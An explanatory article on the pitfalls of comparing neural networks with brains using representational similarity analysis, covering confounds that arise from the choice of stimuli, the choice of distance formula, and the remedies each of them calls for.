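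The task was to complete abstract sequences. People saw seven icons in one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, and chose the eighth (here B). The models received words or symbols instead of icons. The human data were EEG signals from 17 electrodes at the front of the scalp, recorded starting when the eyes settled on an icon. Averaging these signals gave one waveform per pattern, and the correlation distances between waveforms gave a matrix with 28 distinct entries. Each attention head's brain score was the Spearman correlation between its own matrix and the EEG matrix.

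The team measured how much a head contributes to the answer by scrambling the pattern in a prompt, inserting the head's output from intact prompts, and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Across all heads in a model, this patching score was almost unrelated to the brain score. The correlation averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077.

The team then removed heads in order of each score by setting their output to zero, and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

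| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Most consistent coding of the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, but the brain-like heads were much less important than the heads with high patching scores.

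Many of the most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B attended to the symbol that occurs only once in the sequence. Pinier and colleagues call such heads novelty heads. In all 17 models, their attention correlated with where people looked (0.37 on average), yet removing them reduced accuracy less than removing random heads did. In five of the eight patterns, the unique symbol is also the correct answer, so we cannot tell from the data whether people looked at it because it was rare or because it was the answer.

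A noisy brain score would correlate weakly with anything, which could explain part of the result. The score is based on only 28 entries. If these are treated as independent, about 20 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B would score above roughly 0.5 by chance. But the score contains some signal, because in every Llama model it correlated positively with how consistently heads coded the abstract pattern. Removing a head can also have little effect because other heads compensate. Pinier and colleagues cite earlier work in which units that respond to language were both brain-like and important to the model. They say the results need not conflict, because that work selected units differently. Their own finding concerns one task and one EEG measure, but it shows that a high brain score doesn't prove that a component drives the answer.

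### Reading geometry and decisions together

Before combining the two comparisons, the researcher has to decide what score counts as similar. A reasonable standard is the score between copies of the same network trained from different random seeds, or between individual people or animals, on the same stimuli and with the same measure. By this standard, the models' decision variables differ from the monkeys', because the score between models and monkeys (0.29) is well below the score between monkeys (0.57).

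| Geometry | Decisions | What to conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The systems may solve the task in the same way | New stimuli for which rival strategies predict different answers; interventions on the shared features |
| Similar | Different | The systems use the geometry differently, or differ in a weakly represented feature | Readout weights, thresholds and low-variance directions |
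| Different | Similar | The systems reach the same answers through different representations, or differ mainly in what the task ignores | Decision variable correlation; harder stimuli |
| Different | Different | The systems differ on this task, at least in the layers compared | Noise, choice of layer and differences in accuracy |

Similar decisions are weak evidence that two systems are alike when the task is easy. Two systems that are each 99% correct agree on at least 98% of the images. With 500 images, κ then depends on about five errors from each system. The systems have more room to disagree on harder images.

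## Recognising agreement produced by the stimuli

Two systems that use different features can have the same geometry if those features vary together across the stimuli. Suppose one network responds only to whether an object is round, and another only to whether it is glossy. A light bulb and a balloon are both round and glossy, while a dog and a cat are neither. In each network, the distance is 0 between the bulb and the balloon, 0 between the dog and the cat, and 1 for the other four pairs, so the two networks' dissimilarity matrices correlate perfectly. Replacing the balloon with a tennis ball and the cat with a porcelain dog separates the two features.

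| Pair | Roundness network | Gloss network |
|---|---|---|
| light bulb, tennis ball | 0 | 1 |
| light bulb, porcelain dog | 1 | 0 |
| light bulb, dog | 1 | 1 |
| tennis ball, porcelain dog | 1 | 1 |
| tennis ball, dog | 1 | 0 |
| porcelain dog, dog | 0 | 1 |

The correlation falls from 1 to −0.5, although neither network has changed. It is so far below zero only because the set is small; with ten objects of each of the four kinds, it would be −0.03.

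Correlated graded features can also produce agreement between networks. If two features are jointly normally distributed across the stimuli with correlation ρ, the squared distances along them correlate at about ρ². If one network represents only the first feature and another represents only the second, their squared distances would therefore correlate at about 0.81 when ρ is 0.9 or −0.9. Adding stimuli of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not lower it.

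An ordinary confound only has to predict the category. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call a confound second-order if the distances between stimuli on the confounding feature also resemble their distances on the feature of interest. With ten categories, for example, the 45 distances between categories must be in roughly the same order for both features. The paper's four studies test whether and how easily this can happen.

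### Two formulas that agree on one dataset

The first study uses no networks. Each stimulus is a point in a plane, and each of two systems has a formula (a kernel) for the similarity between its internal patterns for stimuli *x* and *y*:

radial-basis kernel: exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²)

cosine kernel: *x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖‖*y*‖).

In the first system, the similarity between two patterns depends only on the straight-line distance between the stimuli, and σ sets how quickly similarity declines with distance. In the second, it depends only on the angle between the stimuli, as seen from the origin. The first system's patterns lie in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the second's lie on a circle.

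The stimuli come from an imaginary population of birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles. Dataset A has 50 birds and 50 bicycles, in tight clusters around the points (1, 8) and (8, 1). Dataset B has 50 dogs and 50 aeroplanes, in looser clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The two centres are 9.9 apart in each dataset, but the cosine between them is 0.25 in A and 1 in B, because (1, 1) and (8, 8) lie in the same direction from the origin. Both systems therefore separate the clusters in A, but the cosine system does not separate the centres in B. The two kernel matrices correlated highly on A and weakly on B with each of Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients.

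Dujmović and colleagues name two effects. In the mimic effect, systems that transform their inputs in very different ways have similar geometries. In the modulation effect, the agreement between two systems changes with the stimuli, although the systems stay the same.

### Networks that rely on one pixel

The second study produced a mimic effect in trained networks. The team fine-tuned VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. Then they searched for ten pixel positions, one per category, whose physical distances from each other had a Spearman correlation above 0.90 with the category distances.

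They added one pixel to every image, at the position assigned to the image's category, and trained more networks on these images. For comparison, they trained other networks on images in which the distances between pixel positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances.

The networks trained with the pixel all classified images perfectly when it was present and performed near chance when it was absent. The normal network did equally well in both cases, so it did not use the pixel. Even so, on images with the pixel, the similarity scores between networks trained with the matching positions and the normal network were about as high as those between two normal networks. The other two arrangements gave much lower scores, although the pixel predicted the category just as reliably. On images without the pixel, all three arrangements gave low scores.

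The score depended on how Dujmović and colleagues arranged the pixels. They argue that this would not have happened if the pixel networks had learned normal features and only the final classifier had ignored them.

The score gives little information about how the networks arrange individual images. It is based on only five images per category, those whose activity patterns were closest to the category's average. Only 100 of the 1,225 image pairs lie within a category, so the score mainly compares how the networks arrange the categories.

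### A planted patch and macaque cortex

The third study replaced the normal network with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques, which had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. Networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images, so the team used a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. They placed the patches so that the distances between them matched the monkeys' category distances, or were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with them. The patch networks started from random weights, so they could not have kept any features from ImageNet.

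With the matching arrangement, the patch networks agreed with IT as closely as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unmodified images did. A statistical supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference (*t*(23) = 0.89, *p* = 0.38). Such a test cannot prove that the scores are equal, and the matrices contained only 28 distances between categories. But when the team compared all 3,200 images individually, the patch networks scored higher than the normal ones. With the other two arrangements, scores were significantly lower.

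The monkeys were recorded viewing the original images, whereas the patch networks received the images with patches added. Their geometries agreed because the team had copied the monkeys' geometry into the patch positions, whereas a natural confound would have to be present in images that both systems saw. The study therefore shows that a high score is compatible with entirely different features, but not that published scores arose this way.

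### The category hierarchy of a standard image set

The fourth study did not use brain data to place the pixels. It used 910 images in six categories: human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The networks trained on 818 of them. Human IT data already existed for the other 92, which came from the 2008 comparison of monkeys and humans.

These categories form a hierarchy that first separates animate from inanimate things, then divides them more finely. The team placed the pixels by hand to follow this hierarchy. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the image and those for animate things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. The team averaged the results over five such arrangements.

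Networks that relied on these pixels agreed with human IT as well as normally trained networks did (*t*(28) = 0.46, *p* = 0.65). Networks trained with a randomly placed pixel for each category agreed significantly less. Pixels that predicted the category were therefore enough to match the normal networks only when their placement followed the category hierarchy.

Many natural properties could follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for example, are probably closer to each other in colour, texture and shape than either is to a ship. A network that used mainly texture and a brain that used mainly shape could then have similar representational geometries, even if nobody chose the stimuli to produce that similarity.

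### When equivalent codes have different matrices

The stimuli can also make two systems look different when they are equally good at the same task. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

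Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ loses no information, because an adjusted readout can still recover the stimulus perfectly. But it changes the distances between neighbouring stimuli. For stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and φ between 0° and 90°, the squared distance is 2 − 2 sin φ cos φ between neighbouring stimuli and remains 2 between opposite ones.

| φ | Neighbouring stimuli | Opposite stimuli |
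|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 22.5° | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At φ = 0°, all the distances are equal, so a Pearson correlation with this matrix is undefined. The other two matrices correlate at exactly 1, although their distances differ. The same four stimuli therefore exaggerate one difference between codes and hide another. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn that a finite set of test stimuli can exaggerate or hide such differences.

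The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If upright images have a special meaning, for instance, φ may matter. Where the symmetry holds, a low score is weak evidence that two systems compute different things. The researchers found the same dependence in networks trained to encode images. They also showed that continued training can make such a code drift, which changes its matrix.

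### Grujičić's argument about mechanism

Even if the stimuli had no confounds, a high score might not identify a shared mechanism. A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon, such as object recognition. On the account of explanation that Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, adopts, a model explains the phenomenon if its variables correspond to the parts and activities of the brain's mechanism and its dependencies correspond to the causal relations between them. She argues that RSA leaves this correspondence underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts:

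1. To compare representations with RSA, a researcher must choose a distance formula.
2. Correlation distance and Euclidean distance treat different aspects of the activity as the representation, so they pick out different types of mechanism.
3. Nothing settles which of these aspects matters for recognising objects.
4. RSA therefore cannot establish which mechanism a network and a brain share.

Suppose a faint picture of a cup evokes the same pattern in the brain as a clear one, but at half the strength. Only Euclidean distance reflects this difference, so a network that responds equally to both pictures could match the brain under other distance formulas but not under that one.

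Grujičić adds that current networks are highly idealised and that researchers build them with little theoretical guidance. In her view, this undermines even the weaker claim that the networks show how the brain might recognise objects. She recommends using more theory to build the models and choosing distance measures that are relevant to the task.

The third step is the most open to challenge because experiments can test it. A researcher could test which distance formula better predicts people's errors, or change the strength of the activity without changing its pattern and see whether recognition suffers. Until there is such evidence for the region in question, the argument is a good reason not to infer a mechanism from a score. But even the right formula would not rule out confounds, since the pixel networks matched the normal ones when the formula was held fixed.

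Some researchers avoid the objection by treating networks as model organisms, which they can use to form hypotheses about the brain even if the networks do not explain it. They take a high score as a reason to test a hypothesis, not as evidence that it is true.

### How far the replies go

A defender of RSA can reply that a geometry was meant to describe only the information available in a system, not its mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues largely agree, and say they object to inferences from RSA rather than to RSA itself. Some philosophers go further and hold that a representation's content consists of its relations to other representations. On this view, systems with the same geometry represent things in the same way by definition.

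The supplement's answer to this is an example from Fodor and Lepore. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent it differently.

The reply about information successfully defends the method, but it also limits what we can conclude from a high score. The pixel networks' activity contained enough information to classify every image with the pixel, but almost none about the categories of images without it. A geometry therefore describes the information available about the stimuli tested, and the same information may not be available about other stimuli. The modulation effect is a problem even for someone who equates representation with geometry.

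Another reply is that the planted confounds were built to match. This is a fair objection to the second and third studies, which searched for positions that reproduced a known geometry. It applies less to the fourth, which used only the category hierarchy, although its pixels still followed that hierarchy by design and predicted the categories perfectly. Dujmović and colleagues call the mistaken inference "probable", but acknowledge that their results cannot show whether second-order confounds drive the scores in existing studies. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, a later workshop paper (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that such confounds likely exist in the datasets researchers use.

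There is less evidence from features that researchers did not plant in the stimuli. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used the same macaque dataset to study how well networks predict IT responses on Brain-Score. They found that a good proportion of the predictivity came from the image backgrounds rather than the objects, so a high score need not reflect object recognition. But this is not a second-order confound, because the backgrounds were random and both the networks and the monkeys may have responded to them. The result also concerns regression scores rather than RSA.

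Features that are only moderately correlated may do less harm. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks on data with correlated features and compared them with RSA. Similarity between networks depended most on the feature they had learned to report, until the other features correlated quite strongly with it. This supports the reply that an accidental match misleads only if it is close, at least for small sets of known features.

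Richer stimuli can narrow the alternatives if they separate features that usually vary together. A single batch of images without the pixel was enough to show that the pixel networks relied on it. But ten times as many photographs from the same source will usually contain the same combinations of features. Adding models helps only if at least one has the rival cause.

Large amounts of data may not identify the right model either. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated odd-one-out choices from each of several models, then checked whether the analysis picked the model that had generated them. It did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices. The paper studied behaviour and refitted each model during evaluation, so the figure does not transfer directly to RSA with fixed models.

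### Remedies and what each can miss

Since no comparator removes a confound, the researcher has to change the stimuli or account for their properties. The tests below start with the most direct.

**Researchers can vary or remove the suspected feature.** If they suspect the background, they can show each object on several backgrounds, using every background equally often for every category. If the score stays high, the pairing of objects and backgrounds can't explain it. This method misses features nobody suspected, and natural images contain too many features to test one by one. Removing a feature can also change others. For example, an object cut out of its background has unusually sharp edges, so a lower score may reflect the strangeness of the image.

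Researchers can test for agreement produced by the stimuli without guessing which feature is responsible. Klabunde and colleagues describe work that generated new images to evoke the same activity in one network as the original images did. The new images need not preserve features that this network ignores, so those features no longer vary together with the ones it uses. The CKA between this network and a second one dropped drastically on the new images. The method requires a network that the researcher can use to generate images, and these images may look meaningless to people. A comparison with a brain would also require recording its responses to the new images.

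**Repeating the comparison on a second stimulus set** can reveal a modulation effect but not its cause. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the four studies, cites a case from real brain data. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found that the correspondence between successive network layers and successive visual areas did not hold for some natural and artificial images.

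A second stimulus set from the same source may share the confound, so a stable score is evidence against it only if the two sets combine the suspected features differently. Even without a confound, the score may drop because the new brain data are noisier or because the new stimuli vary less in the feature that the systems really share. The researcher should therefore estimate the noise ceiling separately for each set.

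When new brain data are too expensive, the researcher can measure the stimulus property suspected of producing the agreement, compute its matrix and control for it with a partial correlation. An inaccurate measurement removes only part of the confound's effect. Suppose two systems' matrices each correlate at 0.8 with the confound's true matrix and share nothing else, so they correlate with each other at 0.64. Controlling for the true matrix would reduce the correlation to zero. If the measured matrix correlates with the true one at only 0.7, the partial correlation is still 0.48, which a reader could easily mistake for agreement about something else.

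The correction can also remove too much. If the matrices for shape and texture correlate at 0.95, controlling for texture leaves only about 10% of the variance in the shape matrix. A low partial correlation would then provide little evidence about whether the systems share a representation of shape, and only new stimuli could separate shape from texture.

**Choose stimuli on which the candidate models disagree.** Dujmović and colleagues recommend the controversial stimuli that Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced in 2020. To use them with RSA, the researcher can:

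1. Compute every candidate model's matrix for a large pool of images.
2. Search for a subset on which these matrices correlate as weakly as possible, or generate images for this purpose.
3. Check that the disagreement remains in networks trained from other seeds, which played no part in the selection.
4. Simulate noisy data from each model and confirm that the analysis identifies the model that generated them.
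5. Collect brain responses to the chosen images and score every model.

In the example of roundness and gloss, the search would replace the balloon and the cat with the tennis ball and the porcelain dog. For the second study's networks, a good stimulus would be a photograph of a dog with the pixel in the position used for aeroplanes. The normal network should place it near the dogs, and the pixel network should place it near the aeroplanes.

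This remedy does not require the researcher to identify the confound, but it can only distinguish between the models in the set. If all of them lack the feature that the brain uses, one will still score highest. Images chosen to distinguish the models may also be unusual, so the highest-scoring model may not be the best one for ordinary photographs. A feature too small to affect any model's matrix will not influence which images are chosen.

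### Warning signs and tests

| Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|
| Most pairs of stimuli come from different categories | Score the pairs within each category separately |
| A model of pixels, backgrounds or category labels scores almost as high as the network | Partial out that model, then vary the property in new stimuli |
| The matrices of two rival features correlate strongly across the stimuli | Combine the features independently, or select stimuli on which their matrices differ |
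| The score changes sharply between stimulus sets | Compare the noise ceilings, then check which features vary together in each set |
| Networks with very different training have nearly the same score | Use controversial stimuli, after testing on simulated data whether they can separate the networks |
| Two systems have similar geometries but make different errors | Remove one suspected feature at a time and compare both the errors and the geometries |
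| The conclusion depends on the distance formula | Test which distance better predicts behaviour, or which aspect of the activity affects it |
| Two systems perform a task equally well but have different geometries | Look for a symmetry in the stimuli, and repeat the comparison with more closely spaced stimuli |
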